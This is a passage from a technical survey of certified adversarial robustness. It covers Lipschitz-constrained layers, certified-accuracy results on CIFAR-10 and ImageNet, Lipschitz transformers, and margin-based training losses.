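where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. To see why this layer can keep its full slope, let W be a single row w of length 1, with τ = 2 and b = 0. When the ReLU is off, the layer returns x unchanged. When it is on, the layer returns x − 2w(w·x), which is the mirror image of x. Both operations preserve lengths.

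With a single ReLU, the layer can sort two numbers as MaxMin does. If w = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and x = (3, 5), the ReLU receives √2, and the layer subtracts (−2, 2) to give (5, 3). If x = (5, 3), the ReLU outputs 0 and the layer leaves x unchanged.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, used this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded region. Their first theorem requires the finished network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the input layer. Working implementations limit that norm to 1, a case the theorem does not cover. Their second theorem covers a new design in which every layer has an explicit limit. This design needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, though the number of layers may have to grow.

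Murari and colleagues extended the first theorem to functions with several outputs, such as ten-class classifiers, but the approximating networks may then exceed the Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues regard the general case as open.

### From free parameters to constrained layers

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal weight matrix non-orthogonal. Most designs therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the orthogonal layer from it with a fixed formula.

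Two designs from 2021 start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley transform,

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

and Singla and Feizi used the matrix exponential in their skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC),

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Both formulas give an orthogonal matrix for any θ. If A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the Cayley transform is a rotation by 90 degrees and the exponential is a rotation by one radian, or about 57 degrees. The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse. SOC must truncate the exponential's series. In this example, keeping three terms gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%, while keeping five gives one that shrinks every vector by 0.6%.

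For convolutions, SOC replaces the powers of A with repeated convolutions, which the network must carry out again for every image, even after training. The Cayley method uses the Fourier transform, as Sedghi and colleagues did to compute singular values, to split the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency. It then applies the formula to each matrix. The resulting kernel would be as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain and transforms the result back at every layer.

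Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, need neither an inverse nor a series:

W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Take the matrix from the power-iteration example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Then θᵀθ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the formula divides the first column of θ by √3 and the second by √2. The spectral norm falls from 1.618 to exactly 1, but the other singular value is only 0.41. If the columns of θ are at right angles to begin with, W is exactly orthogonal.

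Convex potential layers (CPL), by Meunier and others in 2022, are the residual layers described above with the largest permitted step:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b).

They need the spectral norm of θ, which usually comes from power iteration. SLL, by Araujo and others in 2023, uses the diagonal matrix from AOL instead, so that each hidden neuron has its own step size. In its basic form the layer is

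x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

AOL, CPL and SLL allow layers that are far from orthogonal, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that in experiments these layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This is further evidence that a classifier trained for large certified radii needs as much slope as the Lipschitz bound allows.

LiResNet, from 2023, uses a penalty in the training loss to keep the product of its blocks' norms small, rather than fixing L in advance. Each residual block adds a convolution of its input to the input itself, with no activation function inside the block. The block is therefore a linear map, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. With an activation function inside, one would normally have to use a looser bound, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the added part.

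The block reflector (BRO) layers of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, go back to exact orthogonality:

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

In BRO, θ has fewer columns than rows. The layer flips the sign of the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If θ has the single column (1, 1), the layer turns (3, 5) into (−5, −3). The only matrix it has to invert is θᵀθ, which is small when θ has few columns. A square, invertible θ would be useless, because the layer would flip the sign of every input. For convolutions, BRO uses the same Fourier method as the Cayley transform.

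### LipNeXt

LipNeXt does without θ. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and training multiplies them by orthogonal matrices:

W ← W · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix that the optimiser computes from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W never leaves the set. The exponential needs few terms because training steps are small. If A in the earlier example had entries of ±0.03 instead of ±1, the first three terms would stretch vectors by only about one part in ten million. LipNeXt uses more terms when Δ is larger, and once per epoch it replaces each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to clear the accumulated error.

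Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt avoids the problem by not having any. Each block computes

σ(M · Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels (the features stored at each pixel), and p is a learned signal that marks positions in the image. S shifts a different sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. The activation function σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and passes the others through unchanged, so its slope is always 1 or −1.

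Inside the blocks, information travels between pixels only through the shifts. Without them, the certified accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. They claim that such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem is too general as stated, since the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all lengths on a circular signal of three values. It holds when the kernel is small compared with the image, as kernels normally are.

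### Certified accuracy since 2021

The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compiled. The last three columns show certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, all below the customary ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5.

| Network | Weights | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
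| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRO (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
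| BRO, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At the smallest radius, certified accuracy without extra data rose by almost 12 percentage points in five years. At the largest radius, it hasn't improved since 2022, when AOL reached 49.0% but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in the table. Developers can adjust the training loss to raise one of these two accuracies while lowering the other, so a single column is a poor basis for ranking designs.

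Most of the progress seems to come from the rest of the network, its training and its data, rather than from the choice of formula. Hu and colleagues also list seven earlier methods, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO, all trained with generated images. Their certified accuracies at 36/255 range from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley transform, which gave 61.4% in 2021, gives 77.7% in a larger network trained with generated images. Better formulas help mainly by making larger networks practical.

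ImageNet is much harder. The two LipNeXt columns in the next table come from separately trained networks, one for each radius.

| Network | Weights | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered images | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRO | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRO, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
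| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt is 8 points ahead of LiResNet. At 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of the BRO network trained with generated images, despite having more than 20 times as many weights, though LipNeXt was trained without such images. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 57.0%, about 27 points below that of the ordinary Swin transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. This is the accuracy lost in return for a guarantee at a radius of 0.14.

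LipNeXt nonetheless trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the version with a billion weights and 10.5 minutes for the BRO network with 86 million. The Fourier transforms in BRO need complex numbers, which current hardware handles inefficiently.

The same constraints work for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, trained such networks on street scenes and certified images of 1,024×1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds each. An attacker has to divide one ℓ2 budget ε among all the pixels, and changing the class of a pixel with certified radius r uses at least r² of ε². If four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and the budget is 0.3, the attacker can change the class of at most three of them, because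 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 = 0.3². The actual number may be lower, since there may be no single perturbation that changes all three.

### Model size and generated data

Earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at a modest size, but LipNeXt has not yet reached that point on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 400 of the ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, it was 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels, 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, so each gain of three to four points took a network four times as large. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%.

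On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the weights of a LipNeXt trained without generated images added 3.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, which adversarially trained networks also show. When training included generated images, the larger network did better at every radius.

Such images come from a diffusion model, an image generator trained on the original training images. According to Brau and colleagues, Altstidl and others found in 2024 that certified accuracy keeps rising with the number of generated images. Brau and colleagues also report that Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about five points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set in 2025. At that rate, another 20 points would take 16 times as many images, and the rate has to fall as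 accuracy approaches its ceiling.

The 2026 results show the same limit. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million weights, with generated images, added 4.5 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but less than one point at the two larger radii.

### Guarantees in ℓ∞

All these certificates are for the ℓ2 norm, and they cover little of the usual ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, a change can be up to √3,072 (about 55) times as large in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, so an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.9/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

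The alternative is to make each layer 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, which requires the absolute values in every row of its weight matrix to add up to at most 1. But ℓ∞ has no useful counterpart of the orthogonal matrices. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ size of every vector are those that just reorder the coordinates and flip signs, so a square 1-Lipschitz layer that combines coordinates must shrink some changes. For example, the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) meets the limit, but it turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), which is half as large.

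The approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues covers ℓ∞, even for several outputs, so suitable networks exist. Finding these networks by training is difficult, and Anil and colleagues report that networks with ℓ2 constraints are often easier to train. They did train ℓ∞ networks on MNIST, where MaxMin gave higher accuracy on unaltered digits and larger margins than ReLU.

The certificate also has a different constant. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the correct logit by Lε while raising a rival by Lε, so the certified radius is the output margin divided by 2L. The condition printed in Anil and colleagues' paper requires only that the margin exceed Lε/2, which would allow a radius four times too large. For example, if the two logits are x and −x, then L = 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6 and the boundary is 0.3 away, but the printed condition would certify changes of up to 1.2.

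### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the design behind language models and many image classifiers, process their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. An attention layer applies a linear transformation to the tokens and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. In standard dot-product attention, the weights come from a softmax over the products of the tokens, so the input affects both the values being averaged and their weights.

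Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The case of tokens that are single numbers shows why. Let the output for token i be

Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, with pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ).

If xᵢ = 0, all N weights equal 1/N, and the output is the average of the tokens. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/N plus the variance of the tokens. For the three tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Moving the first token slightly away from zero increases the weight on one of the other two and reduces the weight on the other, and the further apart they are, the more the weighted average changes.

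If the tokens stay within a fixed range, the constant is finite but depends on that range. Kim and colleagues proposed an attention layer with a finite constant for all inputs. It scores pairs of tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their product, and uses the same weight matrix for both tokens in a pair. Their ℓ2 bound on its constant grows with the sequence length N, roughly as √N · log N. Going from 64 to 4,096 tokens raises the bound about 18-fold for a single layer.

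Residual connections cause a second problem because a standard transformer block adds its output to its input. Even if the added part is 1-Lipschitz, the bound can double at each block, reaching 4,096 after 12 blocks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the block's input and output, with weights (N − 1)/N and 1/N for a network of N layers. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz in their norm as long as the tokens have a size of at most 1.

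They also limited the weights during training, mostly with an optimiser called Muon, whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the step size η. With Muon, ordinary weight decay puts a strict limit on a weight matrix's spectral norm w. Each step adds at most η to w and removes ηλw, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, so w cannot grow past 1/λ. Spectral normalisation and a method that caps only the singular values above a threshold gave a better balance of accuracy and sensitivity than weight decay did.

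A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in the works of Shakespeare. A network with 145 million weights, trained on text from the internet, did much worse.

| Limit on each layer's norm | Bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | none | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

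The last network also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. Its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify any useful robustness, although the network is probably far less sensitive than the bound implies. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on a much simpler CIFAR-10 network without attention. They compared two versions, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that each classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. Under ℓ2 attacks of increasing size, the version with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly.

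For now, Lipschitz limits seem more useful for keeping transformer training stable than for certifying transformers. Without the usual stabilising components, the versions of Newhouse and colleagues' language model with weight limits still trained, while the version with no limits failed to train at all. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

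## Loss functions that demand a margin

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output margin can shrink under attack, but the margin's initial size depends on the loss function. Some losses penalize a small output margin, and others penalize a small distance to the decision boundary. How robust either kind makes a network depends mostly on how the loss accounts for the network's slope.

### Output margins without a limit on the slope

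The simplest margin loss is the hinge loss, max(0, γ − output margin), which is zero once the output margin reaches a chosen threshold γ. A network can reach γ just by scaling up its logits, without moving the decision boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a network can also have a large output margin at the data points but change rapidly near the boundary. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) explains more generally that a network's layers distort distances, so a large margin at the output need not correspond to a large one at the input.

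Cross-entropy has the same weakness, since it keeps falling as the output margin grows. Chiron and colleagues used it to train an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.95% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.28% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Label smoothing and focal loss, which modify cross-entropy to discourage overconfident predictions, did not help. Robust accuracy was 0.57% with label smoothing and 0.13% with focal loss.

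### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, proposed a loss that targets the input margin. The exact distance to the boundary is too expensive to compute for a deep network, so they treat the logits as linear around each training image. If z_y is the correct logit and z_i a rival, the estimated distance is

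d = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖\*,

where the gradients are with respect to the input and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The loss is max(0, γ − d), combined over the rival classes by taking the sum or the maximum. They also applied it at hidden layers, measuring the distance there instead of at the input.

The estimated distance to the boundary is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it has the same weakness as a gradient penalty, because it uses only the slope at the image. If the gap between two logits is 1 and its slope is 0.1, the estimated distance is 10. But if the slope rises to 10 at a distance of 0.05 and stays there, the boundary is about 0.15 away.

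A shortcut in training makes the problem worse. Differentiating the denominator with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, so Elsayed and colleagues treated it as a constant in each training step. This made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, but the gradient no longer reflects how a steeper network increases the denominator and so lowers d. Doubling all the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the true estimate unchanged. When the denominator is held constant, the same change appears to double the distance.

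In the original ImageNet experiments, Elsayed and colleagues reported 44% accuracy for their margin loss under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, compared with 33% for cross-entropy. The attack must have been weak, though, because an ordinary network should not withstand a budget that large. The ordinary Swin transformer in the gradient-penalty experiments had zero accuracy under AutoAttack at just 1/255. Elsayed and colleagues also used an iterative version of FGSM, but rescaled logits could distort the results of every attack they used.

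### A separate attack distance for each example

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), short for max-margin adversarial training, replaced the linear estimate with a search for the boundary. For each correctly classified training image, the method runs PGD, using the distance stored for that image in the previous epoch as the perturbation limit. It then does a binary search along the direction PGD found to locate the point where the prediction changes. The length of that perturbation becomes the image's new stored distance. If it is below a cap, d_max, the network trains on the boundary point. Misclassified images get the ordinary loss.

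Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, moves the boundary away from the image. Rescaling the logits does not move the boundary, because the two highest logits are equal there and stay equal when both are doubled.

Standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. If the decision boundary is closer than ε to an image, lowering the loss at distance ε may leave the boundary where it is or even move it closer. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of the training images still had a distance below 0.05 after adversarial training with ε = 2.5. With max-margin adversarial (MMA) training and a margin cap of 3, the share was 20.4%.

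The table shows their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. Each network was tested against a combination of PGD attacks, some of them made for other networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against keeping predictions stable under attack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
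| Adversarial training, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to its cap than adversarial training is to its budget. Adversarial training failed completely at 24/255, while MMA with a cap of 32/255 still gave a usable network. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, MMA was less than a point better than adversarial training and well behind TRADES.

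Later attacks widened that gap. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists a robust accuracy of 41.44% at 8/255 for the MMA network with the larger cap, almost six points below the original figure. The larger TRADES network has 53.08%, about the same as before. Ding and colleagues had noticed a possible cause, which is that networks trained only on boundary points had such a flat loss around the images that good perturbations were hard to find with PGD. They added the ordinary loss on unaltered images, with a weight of one third, to make the loss steeper again, but this may not have removed the problem entirely.

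### The 2025 comparison

DyART, which Xu and others introduced in 2023, combines ideas from both methods. It finds the nearest boundary point with the FAB attack. The loss for an image at distance R is exp(−αR)/α, where α is a constant, so images close to the boundary get much more weight. The loss drops to zero beyond a set distance. It also excludes misclassified images, so training has to begin with ordinary cross-entropy. DyART also uses a smooth approximation of the boundary and an explicit formula for how the distance changes with the network's weights.

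In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added several of these components to the linearised loss of Elsayed and colleagues to find out which ones matter. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255, first with APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and then with all of AutoAttack.

| Training loss | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
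|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Linearised margin after ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same with the exponential loss | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Distances from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Distances from FAB, smooth boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The network trained with the exponential loss looks the most robust under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack fools it on almost every image. Gradient masking by large logits would produce this gap, and training with a frozen denominator encourages such logits. Model selection probably widened the gap, since Brooks and colleagues chose these versions for their accuracy under APGD-CE.

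Brooks and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential loss are very beneficial. The AutoAttack column does not support this. Their other conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the distance matters more than an accurate distance, is more convincing. Replacing the linear estimate with FAB did not improve the results, and only DyART, which uses the explicit formula for the gradient, remained robust under AutoAttack. However, they did not test that formula separately from DyART's other components, and all the results come from one small architecture.

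DyART does much better with a larger network and ten million generated images. Ngnawé and colleagues list a WideResNet trained this way with 93.69% accuracy on unaltered images and 63.89% under attack at 8/255. Two other adversarially trained networks of the same design score above 67% under attack.

### Adding a known Lipschitz constant to the loss

If a bound L on the Lipschitz constant is available during training, training can target a certified radius directly. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to every wrong logit before computing the usual loss, where c is the desired radius. After this addition, the correct class has the highest logit only if the certified radius is at least c.

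The addition reduces an image's output margin from m to m − √2 · c · L. Doubling the logits doubles this quantity, which makes a negative value more negative, so scaling up the logits no longer reduces the loss on an image whose value is negative. Training has to raise m relative to L instead. If c is very large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every input.

On a small network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly larger than the median adversarial perturbation that DeepFool found for the ordinary network (0.97). Much of the gain came from a tighter bound. In the ordinary network, L was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, but after Lipschitz-margin training it was only 1.4 times as large.

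They also trained a 16-layer WideResNet on SVHN and attacked it with 100 steps of the Carlini and Wagner attack, without restarts. The last three columns give accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
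| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

The two penalties on the layers' norms were no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that batch normalisation cancels such penalties, whereas their Lipschitz bound L includes the batch normalisation layers. Unlike the penalties, Lipschitz-margin training also enlarges the output margins. The guarantees were much weaker than the measured robustness, with a median certified radius of about 0.03.

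The hinge loss can use L as well. With the threshold set to √2 · L · ε, it becomes

max(0, √2 · L · ε − output margin),

which is zero exactly when the certified radius is at least ε. Images that have reached this radius no longer affect training.

### Offset and temperature

Recent networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant mostly use a version of cross-entropy with two extra constants. This loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct logit, divides all the logits by a temperature τ, then applies the softmax and cross-entropy. Lowering the correct logit has the same effect on the softmax as raising all the others by the same amount, so Lipschitz-margin training is the special case with ξ = √2 · c · L and τ = 1.

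Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the logits (1, 0.5, 0) and the first class is correct. The output margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If the desired radius is 0.5, the matching offset is √2 · 0.5, or about 0.71.

| Temperature | Offset | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Temperature × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.6% | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 33.6% | 1.091 | 1.091 |
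| 0.1 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 11.1% | 2.196 | 0.220 |

At a temperature of 0.1 without an offset, the loss is almost zero even though the radius is too short. Adding the offset corrects this, and as the temperature approaches zero, the temperature times the loss approaches the hinge loss, which is 0.207 here.

The temperature also controls how strongly training concentrates on the images that fall short. A second image, with logits (2, 0.5, 0), has a certified radius of 1.06, which is more than enough. At a temperature of 1 without an offset, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is only about twice as large in magnitude for the first image as for the second. At a temperature of 0.1 with the offset, it is more than 2,000 times as large.

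### An extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have one additional class, meaning "not certified". If class j has the highest ordinary logit, and K_i is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i alone, the extra logit is

max over i ≠ j of [ z_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε ].

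The extra logit is the highest level a rival could reach, relative to z_j, if an attack within ε raised the rival and lowered class j as far as possible. If z_j exceeds it, no such attack can change the prediction. For the logits (1, 0.5, 0) with each K equal to 1 and ε = 0.5, the extra logit is 0.5 + 2 · 0.5 = 1.5, so the network outputs "not certified". A tighter version directly bounds how fast the difference between two logits can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network that bound is √2, which reduces the extra logit to 1.21, still above the top logit of 1.

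The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises the network whenever it cannot certify a training image. Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss modelled on TRADES, which adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy for the difference between the class probabilities with and without the extra class. They reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, using only the product of the layers' spectral norms as the Lipschitz bound.

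They also answer the argument that certificates need local Lipschitz constants. Suppose local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε. Any two of these points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because the balls of radius ε around them cannot overlap. A new classifier can then give every input the label of the nearest point in the set and, with two classes, use the distance to the nearest boundary as its score. This classifier has a slope of 1, makes the same predictions on the set and certifies every point in it with a global constant. A global constant can therefore certify the same points in principle, although training may not find such a function, and the computed bound may be too loose to certify it.

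EMMA (efficient margin maximisation) adjusts the logits of all the incorrect classes before computing cross-entropy, and changes the size of the adjustments during training. GloRo instead adds a single logit for the strongest competing class.

Fazlyab and colleagues add to the loss a penalty that falls as a smooth version of the certified radius grows, and apply it only to correctly classified images. The radius is the smallest value of (z_y − z_i)/L_yi over the rival classes i, where L_yi bounds the slope of z_y − z_i. Multiplying the logits by a constant leaves the exact radius unchanged, so rescaling them does little to reduce the penalty.

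A simpler idea is to subtract γ · max(0, output margin) from the cross-entropy, which rewards large margins. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* criticises this because the gradient jumps where the margin crosses zero and because the reward can dominate the gradient. The reward can dominate because its slope stays the same however large the margin is, while the slope of cross-entropy shrinks as the margin grows.

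The paper also proves that a network with limited capacity cannot make the margin loss small on the whole training set. This suggests that enlarging margins that are already large leaves less capacity for other images. The paper's logit annealing loss is meant to increase the margin for most images rather than extend the largest margins. The BRO networks trained with it were among the best certified networks of 2025.

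### Choosing the Lipschitz constant by calibration

Dividing the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1/τ. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 1/32 is therefore equivalent to training one with L = 32 at a temperature of 1, provided that the offset is rescaled too. The choice of temperature or L affects the result because the loss depends on the size of the logits, so their scale determines which images influence training most. Rescaling the logits after training doesn't affect robustness, since it changes the output margin and L by the same factor.

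Developers usually find a good temperature or L by trial and error. Chiron and colleagues instead use calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A low L keeps the logits close together and makes the network underconfident, while a high L makes it overconfident.

Their method, LiST, sets aside a tenth of the training images. After each epoch it calculates the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on those images and replaces L with L/T. If L is 40 and the network is overconfident with T = 1.25, the next epoch uses L = 32. Once L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, LiST fixes it and continues training on all the images. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values of about 35, within 3% of each other.

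This value cannot be determined from a trained network. When Chiron and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network and rescaled it afterwards, the multiplier that gave the best calibration was only about 1.85. The strict Lipschitz limit had made the network much less accurate, so lower confidence was appropriate.

The table compares their CIFAR-10 networks. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and both robustness columns use the ℓ2 norm.

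| Network | Unaltered images | Calibration error | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 0.79% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 1.17% | 53.04% | 63.06% |
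| Adversarial training | 86.99% | 7.67% | 61.88% | – |

A radius of 36/255 requires an output margin of about 25.6 when L = 128, but only 0.8 when L = 4. Cross-entropy loss is already close to zero at margins well below 25.6, so it gives the network little reason to reach the larger one.

Choosing a network by its calibration does not give the most robust one. Without an offset, LiST does about as well as L = 32 and has far lower certified accuracy than L = 4. The 34.52% is uncertain, because a separate experiment in the paper reports 25.78% for what appears to be the same setting. LiST is more useful with an offset of 3, where it roughly matches the accuracy and robustness of L = 4 and has a calibration error of 1.2% instead of 13.5%. It still trails the BRO network trained without generated images, by about five points in accuracy on unaltered images and more than seven in certified accuracy.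 Chiron and colleagues present LiST as a way to balance accuracy, robustness and calibration, not to achieve the highest certified accuracy.

### When the output margin is informative

Output margins cannot be compared between networks with different slopes, but within one network they may still show which inputs are closest to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. In such a network, for a given limit on perturbation size, a single output-margin threshold separates the inputs whose predicted class an attacker can change from the rest.

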